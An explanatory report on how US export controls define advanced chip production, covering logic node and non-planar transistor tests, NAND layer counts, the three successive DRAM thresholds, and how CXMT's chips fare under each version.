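# How semiconductor export controls define advanced chip production, and how long the definitions last

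## How chips are made and how a control list describes them

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to hold back China's production of advanced computer chips, by restricting both the chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain a list of restricted items and a set of legal definitions. Each entry on the list consists of an item and the technical parameters that determine whether a product falls under it.

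The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) aims its controls at advanced chip production in China, not at all chipmaking there. Chinese factories also make huge numbers of simple chips for cars, appliances and chargers, which the rest of the world buys. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) describes the controls as calibrated to affect advanced production "without significantly impacting global commercial supply chains". To do this, the controls must separate advanced from ordinary production in terms that a seller of machines can check. Chipmakers change their processes every two or three years, but a number in a regulation stays the same until someone amends it. Some kinds of control list entry keep separating advanced from ordinary production as the technology changes, while others stop doing so quite soon, and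 it would be useful to know in advance which kinds will last.

### Logic, DRAM and NAND

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors (electrical switches) and the wiring between them. The US definition of advanced production covers three types of chip.

Logic chips, such as phone processors and the accelerators that train AI models, do the computing. They improve mainly as designers fit more transistors into the same area and make each one switch with less power. In older, planar transistors, current runs through the flat surface of the silicon, under an electrode called the gate that turns the current on and off. In a non-planar transistor, the silicon stands up as a fin or forms a stack of thin sheets, and the gate wraps around it. With the gate wrapped around the silicon, the transistor leaks less current when it is off, so it can shrink further.

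DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a computer's working memory. Each cell stores one bit as an electric charge on a tiny capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. The cell sits where a wordline, which selects a row of cells, crosses a bitline, which carries data in and out. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting it. Manufacturers fit more memory into a given space by shrinking the cell or by stacking several dies (single pieces of silicon). High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory packaged beside AI processors, is a stack of DRAM dies with thousands of vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, running through them.

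NAND flash stores data in the solid-state drives used in laptops and data centers. It traps charge inside an insulated layer, so the data survive when the power goes off. Since the mid-2010s, its makers have increased capacity mostly by stacking more layers of cells.

Each type of chip therefore advances in a different way. A manufacturer can double the capacity of a NAND chip without making its features any smaller, so a measure that works well for logic chips is almost useless for NAND.

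### The manufacturing cycle

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a polished disc of silicon called a wafer. It builds hundreds of chips on the wafer at once by repeatedly running it through the same short cycle.

First, a deposition tool lays a thin film, such as an insulator or a metal, over the whole wafer. The film is sometimes only a few atoms thick. Another machine coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine then shines light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask, and projects a reduced image of the pattern onto the resist. A developer washes away the parts of the resist that the light has changed (or, with some resists, the parts it has not), and an etching tool cuts into the film wherever the resist no longer protects it. Inspection and measuring tools look for defects, check the widths of the lines, and check overlay, which is how accurately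 the new pattern lines up with the one below. The fab strips off the remaining resist and begins the next layer. Between cycles, other machines polish the surface flat or shoot atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts.

An advanced chip needs dozens of patterned layers and many hundreds of separate steps, and the wafer may spend three months or more in the fab. Small error rates compound over so many steps. If each of 500 steps spoils one chip in a thousand, about 61 percent of the chips are good at the end (0.999 to the power of 500). If each step spoils one chip in ten thousand, about 95 percent are good. A fab will therefore pay a great deal for a slightly better machine, and a machine that performs the same step a little less reliably may be a poor substitute.

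Each generation of chips mostly doesn't need its own generation of machines, which makes regulation harder. An etching tool removes material to a certain depth and with a certain precision, and any process that needs that depth and precision can use it. Even on the most advanced chips, only some layers have the finest patterns. The upper layers of wiring are coarse, and the fab can print them with machines that also work for much older products.

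Fabs can also make finer patterns than a machine can print in one pass. If a lithography machine can print lines no closer than 80 nanometers apart (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter), the fab can print one set, shift the pattern by half the gap and print a second set in between. The finished lines are then 40 nanometers apart. This adds steps and cost, and it requires much more precise overlay. Owners can modify tools after delivery as well. Because of this possibility, BIS added a warning sign for exporters in December 2024, which applies when a customer asks for service on a machine that a third party has altered for a more advanced use.

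An entry on a tool is therefore always something of a compromise. If BIS sets the parameters narrowly, advanced fabs can do a lot with the machines just outside them, but if it sets them broadly, they cover machines that ordinary fabs also need.

### Why "14 nanometers" is not a measurement

The industry names each generation of manufacturing process, or technology node, after a length. Until roughly the mid-1990s, that length was about equal to both the length of the process's transistor gates and the half-pitch of its finest wiring. Half-pitch is half the distance between the centers of neighboring parallel lines in a regular pattern, so it is close to the width of one line.

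Manufacturers then found ways to shorten the gate faster than they could tighten the wiring, so the two measurements no longer matched. On Intel's 130-nanometer process of the early 2000s, the gates were only 60 to 70 nanometers long. Each generation still aimed to halve the area, which means shrinking each side of a square to about 0.7 of its length, so the names kept falling by that factor (90, 65, 45, 32, 22). In the 2010s fins let manufacturers improve the transistor without shrinking everything around it, and the names no longer corresponded to any single dimension. Intel's 14-nanometer process placed its gates 70 nanometers apart and its finest wires 52 nanometers apart. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC went from a 20-nanometer to a 16-nanometer name when it added fins, but kept essentially the same wire spacing.

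A regulation that refers to "14 nanometers" therefore has to define the term. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, section 772.1 of the Export Administration Regulations, defines "technology node" by the labels in one figure of the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, a planning document by industry engineers. The double label "16/14" covers manufacturers that chose either number for the same generation. A manufacturer cannot avoid the definition just by renaming its process, because it would still have to match that process to a label in the 2016 figure.

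The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still sees a practical merit in nodes. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it argued that its controls would work better with metrics such as node, which a foundry (a fab that makes chips to other companies' designs) can verify at once. By contrast, it said, a customer can misstate a finished chip's performance, and the foundry may struggle to work it out from a design file. That seems right for the foundry, which knows which of its own processes it is running. But a company selling etching machines to the foundry cannot see the production line and may have to rely on what the foundry discloses.

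### Listing the tool or restricting the factory

BIS can restrict a chipmaking tool either by listing it or by restricting whatever goes to a certain kind of fab.

The Commerce Control List gives every entry a code. The first digit is one of ten broad categories, and 3 is electronics. The next letter gives the type of item: A for equipment and components, B for test, inspection and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. The entry 3B001 covers machines for making electronics, and 3A090 covers certain high-performance chips. To find out whether an entry applies, the exporter compares the product's specifications, which the seller usually knows better than anyone, with the entry's parameters. But a machine that falls just short of the parameters is outside the entry, no matter how advanced the buyer's fab is.

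An end-use control depends on what the customer will do with the item. The main one for chipmaking is section 744.23 of the EAR, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) titles *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. It applies in addition to the control list and can cover any item under US export jurisdiction, listed or not, when the exporter has "knowledge" that the item is going to a use the section describes, such as making advanced chips in China. Knowledge includes having reason to know. Sellers therefore have to find out what happens inside another company's factory, which is hard enough that companies asked the government to name the advanced fabs publicly. BIS reported those requests in December 2024, when it added a group of companies to its Entity List of organizations that need a license to receive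 certain goods.

A license requirement means that the exporter must apply to BIS and wait for approval before shipping. BIS judges the application under the review policy it has attached to the requirement. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve, so most companies treat the requirement as a ban. BIS reviews some sales to Entity List companies case by case if an unrestricted foreign product does the same job, presumably because a refusal would only send the order to a competitor.

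The requirements for chipmaking tools apply mainly to Macau and to the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR), which include China. BIS also writes exceptions. One from December 2024 lets certain restricted fabs buy older equipment without a license as long as they are not making advanced chips. The exporter must notify BIS 45 days before shipping and confirm every year that nobody is using the machines for advanced production. One company was eligible when BIS issued the exception.

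### The current definition

The end-use control and the exception both depend on what counts as an advanced chip. The EAR's term is "advanced-node integrated circuit", and a chip qualifies if it meets any one of the criteria for its type. The table gives the Bureau of Industry and Security's text as of August 11, 2026.

| Chip type | Advanced if it has | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Non-planar transistors, or a production node of 16/14 nanometers or less | Node labels from the 2016 roadmap |
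| NAND | 128 layers or more | Count of layers |
| DRAM | A memory cell area below 0.0026 square micrometers | Wordline dimension times bitline dimension |
| DRAM | A memory density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter | Capacity divided by the area of the die, or by the footprint of the stack or package |
| DRAM | More than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die | Count of vertical connections |

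A square cell with an area of 0.0026 square micrometers would be about 51 nanometers on each side. A die that holds 16 gigabits and measures 100 square millimeters has a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter, which is below the limit. Stacking eight of these dies on the same footprint raises the density to 1.28 gigabits per square millimeter, more than six times the limit.

Two parts of the EAR use the definition. Part 734 covers which goods fall under US jurisdiction, and part 744 covers end uses and end users. A factory that makes a chip in the table, such as a NAND chip with 128 layers, counts as an advanced fab, and the rules restrict what other companies may send to it. The definition does not restrict sales of the chips themselves, so the NAND chip needs no export license on account of its layer count.

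### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The series began on October 7, 2022, with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS created entries 3A090 for high-performance chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them and 3B090 for chipmaking tools, and added the end-use control in section 744.23. It also added two foreign direct product rules, which apply US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. The thresholds for logic and NAND were the same as today's, but the DRAM threshold was a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less.

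A year later BIS published two rules on the same day. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), effective November 17, 2023, moved the tools from 3B090 into the existing entries 3B001 and 3B002, added more tools, and required licenses for shipments to Macau and all of Country Group D:5. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reset the parameters for AI chips. BIS had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

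In September 2024 BIS added entries to match controls that partner countries had adopted. In a much larger rule on December 2, 2024, it revised eight existing entries, added eight more, brought HBM onto the list as 3A090.c, and wrote two further foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools. It also dropped half-pitch from the DRAM definition, because fabs could raise memory density substantially without reaching a half-pitch of 18 nanometers. BIS replaced it with a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometers or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter.

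Those figures lasted about six weeks. On January 16, 2025, BIS amended parts of the December rule in a new rule that was mainly about how foundries should vet their customers. For DRAM, BIS raised the cell area limit to 0.0026, lowered the density limit to 0.20, and added the count of vertical connections. Both new limits widened the definition, so larger cells and less dense chips now count as advanced.

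The latest rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It mainly concerns data centers abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also leaves foundries fewer ways to show that an advanced logic chip is not a restricted AI chip. BIS's summary of the rule mentions no change to the definition of an advanced-node chip or to the entries on tools.

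The logic and NAND thresholds have not changed in four years, the DRAM threshold is in its third version, and the AI chip parameters had to be fixed after one year. These dates are weak evidence of how well the definitions work, since a threshold can stay in the regulations simply because nobody has got around to changing it. A threshold has stopped working if fabs can reach the same capability without crossing it, as happened with DRAM half-pitch. It has also stopped working, less visibly, if ordinary products have advanced past it, so that the restriction falls on factories that no one would now call advanced. Controls on tools can also fail if a Chinese company learns to build the machine. In December 2024, BIS cited China's funding of its own toolmakers as a reason for tightening the controls.

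## Logic chips: the 16/14 nanometer line and non-planar transistors

A logic chip counts as advanced if it meets either the node test (16/14 nanometers or less) or the architecture test (non-planar transistors). The two tests overlap almost completely, because nearly every process at 16/14 nanometers or below uses non-planar transistors and very few older processes do. In the few cases where the tests give different results, the architecture test is much more reliable.

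### From planar transistors to fins and sheets

In a transistor, current flows from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, through a silicon channel. In a planar transistor, the gate controls the channel from one side only. The industry used this design for about fifty years. But as manufacturers shortened the channel, the drain came so close to the source that its electric field reached into the silicon beneath the gate, and current leaked along a path that the gate barely affected.

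Engineers measure the gate's control by how many millivolts of gate voltage it takes to change the leakage current tenfold. In an ordinary transistor at room temperature, this number can't go below about 60. Suppose a transistor switches on at 300 millivolts. If it needs 100 millivolts per tenfold change, as a very short planar transistor might, then turning the gate voltage down to zero cuts the current by a factor of 10^(300/100), or 1,000. If it needs only 70, the factor is 10^(300/70), or about 19,000. Most of the billions of transistors on a chip are idle at any moment, so cutting their leakage by a further factor of 19 makes a large difference to how many a designer can include.

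The FinFET (fin field-effect transistor) achieves this by standing the channel upright. The fab etches the silicon until only thin fins remain, then lays the gate over them so it touches each fin on three sides. On Intel's 14-nanometer process, the fins are about 8 nanometers wide and 42 tall, and they repeat every 42 nanometers. Current runs along both sides and the top, so each fin has about 92 nanometers of controlled surface (42 + 42 + 8) in 42 nanometers of wafer. The transistor therefore also carries more current for its size.

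Fins have limits too, since a fab can make them only so narrow. To make a gate-all-around transistor, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium, and fills the gaps with gate material, which surrounds each remaining sheet of silicon. Samsung began making these transistors in 2022 at its 3-nanometer node, and TSMC and Intel followed in 2025. The industry plans to stack these transistors on top of one another next. All of these designs are non-planar, so BIS has not needed to amend the architecture test to cover them.

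A planar successor to today's transistors could fall outside the non-planar test. Some researchers build transistors from sheets of material only a few atoms thick, which a gate can control well from one side. In 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai made a processor with 5,900 of them. That is too few to matter for now, but a mature version might well be planar, and then only the node test would apply.

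Intel introduced FinFETs at 22 nanometers in 2011, and Samsung and TSMC followed about four years later at 14 and 16 nanometers respectively. In between, TSMC offered a planar 20-nanometer process. It cost considerably more than the 28-nanometer process because it needed extra patterning steps, and it performed only modestly better. Most designers who could do without FinFETs therefore stayed at 28 nanometers or older nodes. So when BIS chose its line in 2022, relatively few products used planar processes just outside it.

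Fins also require skills that a planar fab lacks, such as etching billions of identical narrow walls and coating their sides with films of even thickness. A fab that has learned these skills at 14 nanometers uses them again at 7. Unlike most numbers in process names, the 16/14 nanometer line therefore marks a real step in manufacturing ability.

### A legal term that points to a 2016 figure

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the term "technology node" without defining it. A commenter objected that the term has no consistent technical meaning, and that repeated patterning lets a machine built for larger features produce smaller ones. BIS agreed, and in October 2023 it added a note tying the term to the 2016 edition of the industry's roadmap. In the current wording, "the term technology node refers to the Logic Industry 'Node Range' figure" in the roadmap's "More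 Moore" white paper.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also began using the 16/14 nanometer line in rules for foundries and packaging companies, so it defined the line separately. Under that definition, the 16/14 nanometer node "is indicated in the Logic Industry 'Node Range' figure" of the same white paper. Both the definition and the note provide a web link but don't specify a length.

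Naming one edition prevents later revisions of the roadmap from moving the line, which was a real risk. Frazzoli (2020), in *Semiconductor industry now “barely in the 18 nm generation” according to IEEE*, reports that the engineers behind the 2020 edition were frustrated with commercial node names and wanted a node to mean the half-pitch of the tightest layer of metal wiring, as it once had. The most advanced chips of 2020, sold as 5-nanometer products, had wires 36 nanometers apart, so by this measure they belonged to the 18-nanometer generation. If BIS had measured nodes that way, the "16/14 nanometers or less" test would have missed the most advanced logic chips, and only the architecture test would have covered them.

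The disadvantage is that BIS has written into law labels that the roadmap's engineers came to regard as unrelated to anything on the chip. Companies have also introduced names that don't match the old labels, such as 12 and 18 nanometers or Intel's 18A, and the definition gives no method for classifying them.

A roadmap is also partly a forecast. For DRAM, BIS conceded in January 2025 that the roadmap's dimensions came from a theoretical model and did not match the chips fabs were producing. It has made no such correction for logic. The logic labels may be more accurate, but errors in them would rarely be noticed, because the architecture test covers almost every chip that the node test might miss.

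### How far one name can stretch

Manufacturers publish the main dimensions of their processes at engineering conferences. Gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next, and metal pitch is the distance between neighboring wires.

| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Finest metal pitch (nm) | Transistors per square millimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 14 nm | 70 | 52 | about 38 million |
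| Samsung 14 nm | 78 | 64 | about 33 million |
| TSMC 16 nm | 90 | 64 | about 29 million |
| Intel 22 nm | 90 | 80 | about 15 million |

All four use FinFETs. The densities follow a formula that Intel proposed in 2017: density = 0.6 × (transistors in a simple logic gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a flip-flop ÷ its area), where a flip-flop is a larger circuit that stores one bit. The weights represent a typical mix of circuits, and a real chip usually has a lower density. Outside analysts estimated the densities for Samsung and TSMC.

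Multiplying the two pitches gives a rough measure of how much area a process needs. The product is 3,640 square nanometers for Intel's 14-nanometer process and 5,760, or 58 percent more, for TSMC's 16-nanometer process. Intel's advantage in transistor density is smaller, about 30 percent, because density also depends on the height of each circuit, measured in wires, which designers choose. By either measure, two processes under the same legal label differ by a considerable part of what the industry would normally call a generation. By the half-pitch measure, Intel's would be a 26-nanometer process and TSMC's a 32-nanometer process.

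TSMC kept the same pitches (90 and 64 nanometers) when it moved from its planar 20-nanometer process to its 16-nanometer process, which added fins. A fab running the 20-nanometer process meets neither test, although it prints wiring as fine as that of an advanced fab. Intel's 22-nanometer process has looser wiring than TSMC's 20-nanometer process but counts as advanced because it has fins.

So replacing the arbitrary label with a limit on gate pitch or metal pitch would not reproduce the present line. A limit tight enough to exclude planar 20-nanometer production from the controls would also exclude TSMC's 16-nanometer process. A pitch limit could work only if BIS were willing to move the line.

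### When the tests disagree

Intel's 22-nanometer process is too old to meet the node test, but it counts as advanced under the architecture test because its transistors have fins. The fab knows it is making fins, and a teardown laboratory can identify them from a single chip by slicing through the silicon and photographing the cut under an electron microscope. A tool supplier has less direct evidence but often knows too. The Bureau of Industry and Security observed in 2023 that equipment exporters typically keep staff at the customer's site to help run the machines. An engineer who tunes an etching tool to cut fins knows what they are for, while a company that only ships spare parts from a warehouse doesn't know what the customer is making.

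TSMC also sells a 22-nanometer process, but this is a slightly shrunken version of the company's planar 28-nanometer process, so it is not advanced. An exporter cannot tell from the number alone whether a 22-nanometer process is advanced and has to find out whether its transistors are planar.

A planar silicon-on-insulator process at 12 nanometers presents the opposite problem. The channel is a film of silicon a few nanometers thick on a layer of insulator. Because there is no deep silicon for current to leak through, the transistor needs only a gate on top and can remain planar. GlobalFoundries announced such a process, 12FDX, in 2016, but the version it has sold in volume is at 22 nanometers.

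The 12-nanometer version could count as advanced only under the node test. Its name doesn't strictly decide the matter, because BIS defines the node by the 2016 labels and somebody must match the process to one of them. Still, most people would take 12 to be less than 14, and a fab that advertised 12 nanometers to its customers would struggle to convince the US government that it meant something older. A teardown laboratory could measure every pitch on the chip but couldn't give a legal answer, because the regulation contains no pitch to compare them with. A tool supplier would depend on what the fab chose to disclose.

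Samsung and STMicroelectronics announced a planar silicon-on-insulator process at 18 nanometers in 2024. Judged by its name alone, the process falls just outside the node test. In August 2023, when the US Treasury Department first outlined its restrictions on American investment in Chinese chipmakers, it named silicon-on-insulator chips of this type as an example of what the logic line should include. The export definition doesn't mention them, and BIS could remove much of the doubt by stating whether the definition covers them.

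Chipmakers often rename their processes, usually for marketing. TSMC's 12-nanometer process is an improved version of its 16-nanometer one, and in 2021 Intel renamed one of its 10-nanometer processes "Intel 7". The Chinese foundry SMIC has used names such as N+1 and N+2, which don't include a size in nanometers. A fab that wanted to escape export controls would switch to a larger number, for example by calling its 14-nanometer process "20-nanometer class".

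Renaming a process that has fins doesn't change its status, because the architecture test still covers it, and a laboratory can check for fins without the fab's cooperation. Renaming a planar process could be harder to counter. BIS can insist that the fab match its process to the 2016 labels, but the fab could dispute the classification, since a planar process with TSMC's pitches could plausibly be either a dense 20-nanometer process or a loose 16-nanometer one.

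A fab in China that refuses to say whether its chips are advanced makes it harder for itself to buy equipment. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that a company selling chipmaking equipment needs a license if it knows the equipment will make chips in China but can't tell whether they will be advanced. This rule probably matters more than teardowns for day-to-day enforcement, because a laboratory can't take a chip apart until it is on sale, and by then the machines that made it may have been running for a year or more. A teardown can still expose a false statement and affect the next shipment of equipment.

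### Whether the line is in the right place

When BIS set the 16/14-nanometer line, 14-nanometer chips had been on sale for eight years and Samsung had just begun making 3-nanometer ones. The leading fabs now make 2-nanometer chips, five generations beyond the line (10, 7, 5, 3 and 2). BIS chose a node that was already old, so the definition is not necessarily outdated. Whether BIS should now choose a newer node depends on what the controls are for.

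Earlier US policy had aimed to keep China a couple of generations behind. Under that policy, the line should move as leading chipmakers advance. Once they reach 2 nanometers, it might move to 5 nanometers. In September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, national security adviser Jake Sullivan rejected a fixed gap and argued that the United States should keep the largest lead it could in advanced chips. If that is the aim, leading chipmakers' progress is no reason to let China's fabs advance.

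Old chips can also do serious work. TSMC made Nvidia's V100 accelerator on its 12-nanometer process, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020. Newer accelerators do several times as much computation per unit of electricity, so nobody with a choice would build a large cluster of V100s today. But a country that couldn't buy anything better could still do a lot with chips of this class if it were willing to pay for the electricity.

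A stronger reason for keeping the line is that a 14-nanometer fab already has the skills and many of the machines needed for 7 nanometers. SMIC has already made that move. If BIS shifted the line to 7 nanometers, toolmakers could sell unlisted machines to 14-nanometer fabs without an end-use license, and the fabs could convert later. Another reason is that the Treasury's investment restrictions repeat both logic tests, according to the law firm Pillsbury's summary *prohibited and notifiable transactions*, so a change by BIS alone would leave two definitions of an advanced logic fab.

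Those who find the line too strict can point to the ordinary products that companies now make with FinFETs. TSMC and three European partners are building a plant in Dresden, mainly for car and industrial chips, that will run 16- and 12-nanometer FinFET processes alongside planar 28- and 22-nanometer ones. The 16/14 line was convenient because it fell in a gap in the market, but that gap is closing as ordinary products cross the line. Nvidia's V100 falls outside the limits on AI chips that BIS published in January 2025, so a Chinese fab could count as advanced for making a chip that Nvidia could sell to China without an AI-chip license.

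The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US industry's trade group, made a related complaint about the rule that makes foundries presume an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used to train AI. Apple's A10 phone processor, a 16-nanometer chip, has 3.3 billion transistors and the V100 accelerator has 21 billion, so a transistor count distinguishes them even though the node doesn't. This is a good argument for classifying finished chips by transistor count, but it doesn't help define an advanced fab, because a factory that can make the phone chip has most of what it needs to make the accelerator.

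Another US regulation also supports the case that the line is too loose. The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidizes chip factories in the United States and limits how far recipients may expand in China, except in "legacy" chips. Section 231.107 of the subsidy rules (eCFR, *Legacy semiconductor*) requires a legacy logic chip to be planar, of the 28-nanometer generation or older, and made without advanced three-dimensional packaging. Packaging is not a criterion for logic chips in the export definition. Planar logic chips at 22 and 20 nanometers are therefore too new to be legacy under the subsidy rules but are not advanced under the export definition.

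BIS could close this gap by moving its line up to 22 nanometers, which would affect few fabs. Moving it to 28 would also cover ordinary chips that China makes for customers around the world, a trade BIS has tried not to restrict. Even then, a fab could buy machines for older planar chips and later use some of them to make fins, because the end-use control depends on what the seller knows, or has reason to know, when it ships the machine, whichever node BIS chooses.

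## DRAM: from half-pitch to cell area, density and vertical connections

BIS has left the logic line where it drew it in 2022, but it has written the DRAM line three times.

| Date | A DRAM chip is advanced if it has |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | A half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less |
| December 2024 | A cell area below 0.0019 square micrometers, or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter |
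| January 2025 (current) | A cell area below 0.0026 square micrometers, or a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

BIS meant all three versions to cover roughly the same generation of chips, and the last two to cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well. The December version did not cover that generation because BIS had taken its numbers from a model of a DRAM cell, and the cells in real chips are about a third larger.

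### From half-pitch to cell area

Engineers write the half-pitch as F and describe a DRAM cell's area by how many squares of side F would fill it. For well over a decade, most manufacturers have used a layout of six squares, or 6F². In the ideal form of this layout, the wordlines repeat every 2F and the bitlines every 3F, so each cell takes up a rectangle of 2F by 3F. At a half-pitch of 18 nanometers, the rectangle measures 36 by 54 nanometers and has an area of 1,944 square nanometers, or 0.00194 square micrometers.

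A limit on half-pitch therefore limits cell area only while all manufacturers use the same layout. Manufacturers are developing a 4F² layout, in which the transistor stands upright. At a half-pitch of 20 nanometers, a 4F² cell would occupy 1,600 square nanometers. That is 18 percent less than an ideal 6F² cell at 18 nanometers, but the 2022 test would still have classed the chip as ordinary. Stacking was another way around the test, since it raises density without changing the half-pitch.

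The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave both reasons when it dropped half-pitch in December 2024. It added that the old test did not capture HBM, without which an AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. BIS said it wanted to prevent future workarounds, especially those used to produce HBM for AI chips, without changing the current impact of the controls.

BIS specified that the new measure, cell area, accounts for both the transistor and the capacitor. A more compact layout reduces cell area, so a fab that adopts one reaches the limit sooner, whatever its half-pitch.

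### Deriving the density limit

BIS took both December limits from the industry roadmap's parameters for 18-nanometer DRAM, a cell area of 0.00194 square micrometers and a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. It rounded the cell area down and set the area test at less than 0.0019 square micrometers. This lowered the equivalent half-pitch to 17.8 nanometers (√(1,900 ÷ 6)), so a chip with ideal cells at exactly 18 nanometers, which the 2022 test covered, no longer met the area test.

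The cell area provides a check on the legal density figure of 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. At 0.00194 square micrometers per cell, a square millimeter has room for about 515 million cells, each storing one bit. Memory makers count 2^30 bits (about 1,074 million) as a gigabit, so a die covered entirely with cells would have a density of 515 ÷ 1,074, or 0.48 gigabits per square millimeter. The legal figure is 60 percent of this.

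The other 40 percent of the die area does not hold usable memory cells. Each bitline needs an amplifier to detect the tiny charge from one cell, and each wordline needs a circuit to drive it. The die also holds address decoders, power circuits, external connections and spare cells that replace faulty ones. A manufacturer can therefore raise density by shrinking these circuits, without changing the cell.

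The December rule set the limit in gigabits, but its note on measurement mistakenly referred to gigabytes, which are eight times as large. Anyone who followed the note literally would have calculated one-eighth of the true density. BIS corrected the error in January.

### How real cells differ from the model

The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected its limits in January 2025, after comparing the roadmap's model with production data. Samsung's first 18-nanometer chip gives a rough idea of how much the two differed. Choe (2017), of TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and measures them, found a cell area of 0.0026 square micrometers and a density of 0.189 gigabits per square millimeter. The cell is 34 percent larger than the roadmap's, taking up about 8F² instead of 6F² at a half-pitch (F) of 18 nanometers.

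Choe took 18 nanometers to be the smallest half-pitch in the chip's active pattern, the strips of silicon that hold the transistors. The ideal formula assumes the wordlines and bitlines are equally tight, but a manufacturer may have good reasons to space some farther apart.

BIS did not name the chips it had studied, but its new limit on cell area is the same as Samsung's figure. In practice, the new limit put the threshold back roughly where BIS had meant it to be in 2022, although by formula the half-pitch rose from 18 nanometers to almost 21. In an ideal 6F² layout, 0.0026 square micrometers corresponds to a half-pitch of 20.8 nanometers (the square root of 2,600 ÷ 6). BIS acknowledged that the change brought in DRAM factories that the December definition had left out.

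A die made up entirely of memory cells, each with an area of 0.0026 square micrometers, would hold 0.36 gigabits per square millimeter. The new density limit of 0.20 is 56 percent of that figure, and Samsung's chip reached 53 percent.

Samsung's 18-nanometer chip is very close to the new limits and may fall just outside the definition. The definition requires a cell area below 0.0026, and TechInsights' figure has only two significant digits, so the true area could be slightly more or less. The chip's density of 0.189 is too low to meet the density test. Choe gives a density of 0.191, also too low, for a phone memory chip of the same generation from SK Hynix, the other large South Korean memory maker. Micron's following generation, with a cell area of 0.0024 and a density of 0.205, meets both tests. The current limits therefore match "18 nanometers or less" reasonably well, but not exactly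 at the boundary.

Choe also describes a Micron chip that shows why BIS needs both measures. Micron shrank the die by improving the circuits around the cells without changing the cell design, so density rose but cell area stayed the same.

### CXMT's chips under the three versions

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker, so its chips are the most important test of the definition. Its first DRAM product was an 8-gigabit chip, and TechInsights' *CXMT CXDQ3A8AM-CG 2x nm 8 Gb DDR4 SDRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* gives its feature size as 22 nanometers. Around the start of 2025, TechInsights took apart a PC memory module and found sixteen chips made with a much newer CXMT process, which it calls G4. A copy of its results on the industry forum SemiWiki gives a die area of 66.99 square millimeters for 16 gigabits, which matches the reported density of 0.239 gigabits per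 square millimeter.

The table uses TechInsights' feature size as the half-pitch. The cell area for CXMT's G3 process is calculated from TechInsights' finding that the G4 cell is 20 percent smaller (0.0020 ÷ 0.8).

| Chip | Feature size (nm) | Cell area (µm²) | Density (Gb/mm²) | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT, first 8-gigabit die | 22 | 0.0045 | 0.102 | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary |
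| CXMT, G3 process | 18 | about 0.0025 | not given | Advanced | Ordinary | Advanced |
| CXMT, G4 process, 16-gigabit die | 16 | 0.0020 | 0.239 | Advanced | Ordinary | Advanced |

The G3 density would not change the result for December 2024. CXMT would have had to fill 77 percent of the die with cells of that size to exceed 0.288, and it filled only 51 percent with G4.

So although BIS wrote the December definition to close a future loophole, the definition left out the best chip of China's largest DRAM maker, which the 2022 definition had covered. The G4 cell was about 5 percent too large to count, and the density was 17 percent too low. The gap probably did little harm. Companies had to comply with the December definition from December 31, 2024, and with the corrected January one from January 31, 2025, and few fabs could have ordered and received much equipment in that month. Even if BIS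 had not corrected the figures, CXMT's next process might have met the December definition, since a 15-nanometer cell with the same proportions as the G4 cell would have an area of about 0.0018 square micrometers.

TechInsights' measurements of the G4 chip also show where the ideal formula is inaccurate. At a feature size of 16 nanometers, the formula gives a spacing of 32 nanometers between wordlines and 48 between bitlines. TechInsights measured 41.7 and 47.9. The bitline spacing nearly matches the formula, but the wordline spacing is 30 percent larger than predicted, which makes the cell 30 percent larger too.

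The same measurements show a problem with half-pitch as a legal test, which is that a chip has more than one. The strips of active silicon repeat every 29.8 nanometers, so their half-pitch is 14.9 nanometers. The half-pitch is 20.9 nanometers for the wordlines and 24 for the bitlines. A lawyer for CXMT could have argued that two of the three were above the 18-nanometer threshold, though the argument might well have failed, since the industry names DRAM generations after the smallest features. Cell area avoids this dispute because it is a single figure, the wordline pitch multiplied by the bitline pitch, which here is 1,997 square nanometers.

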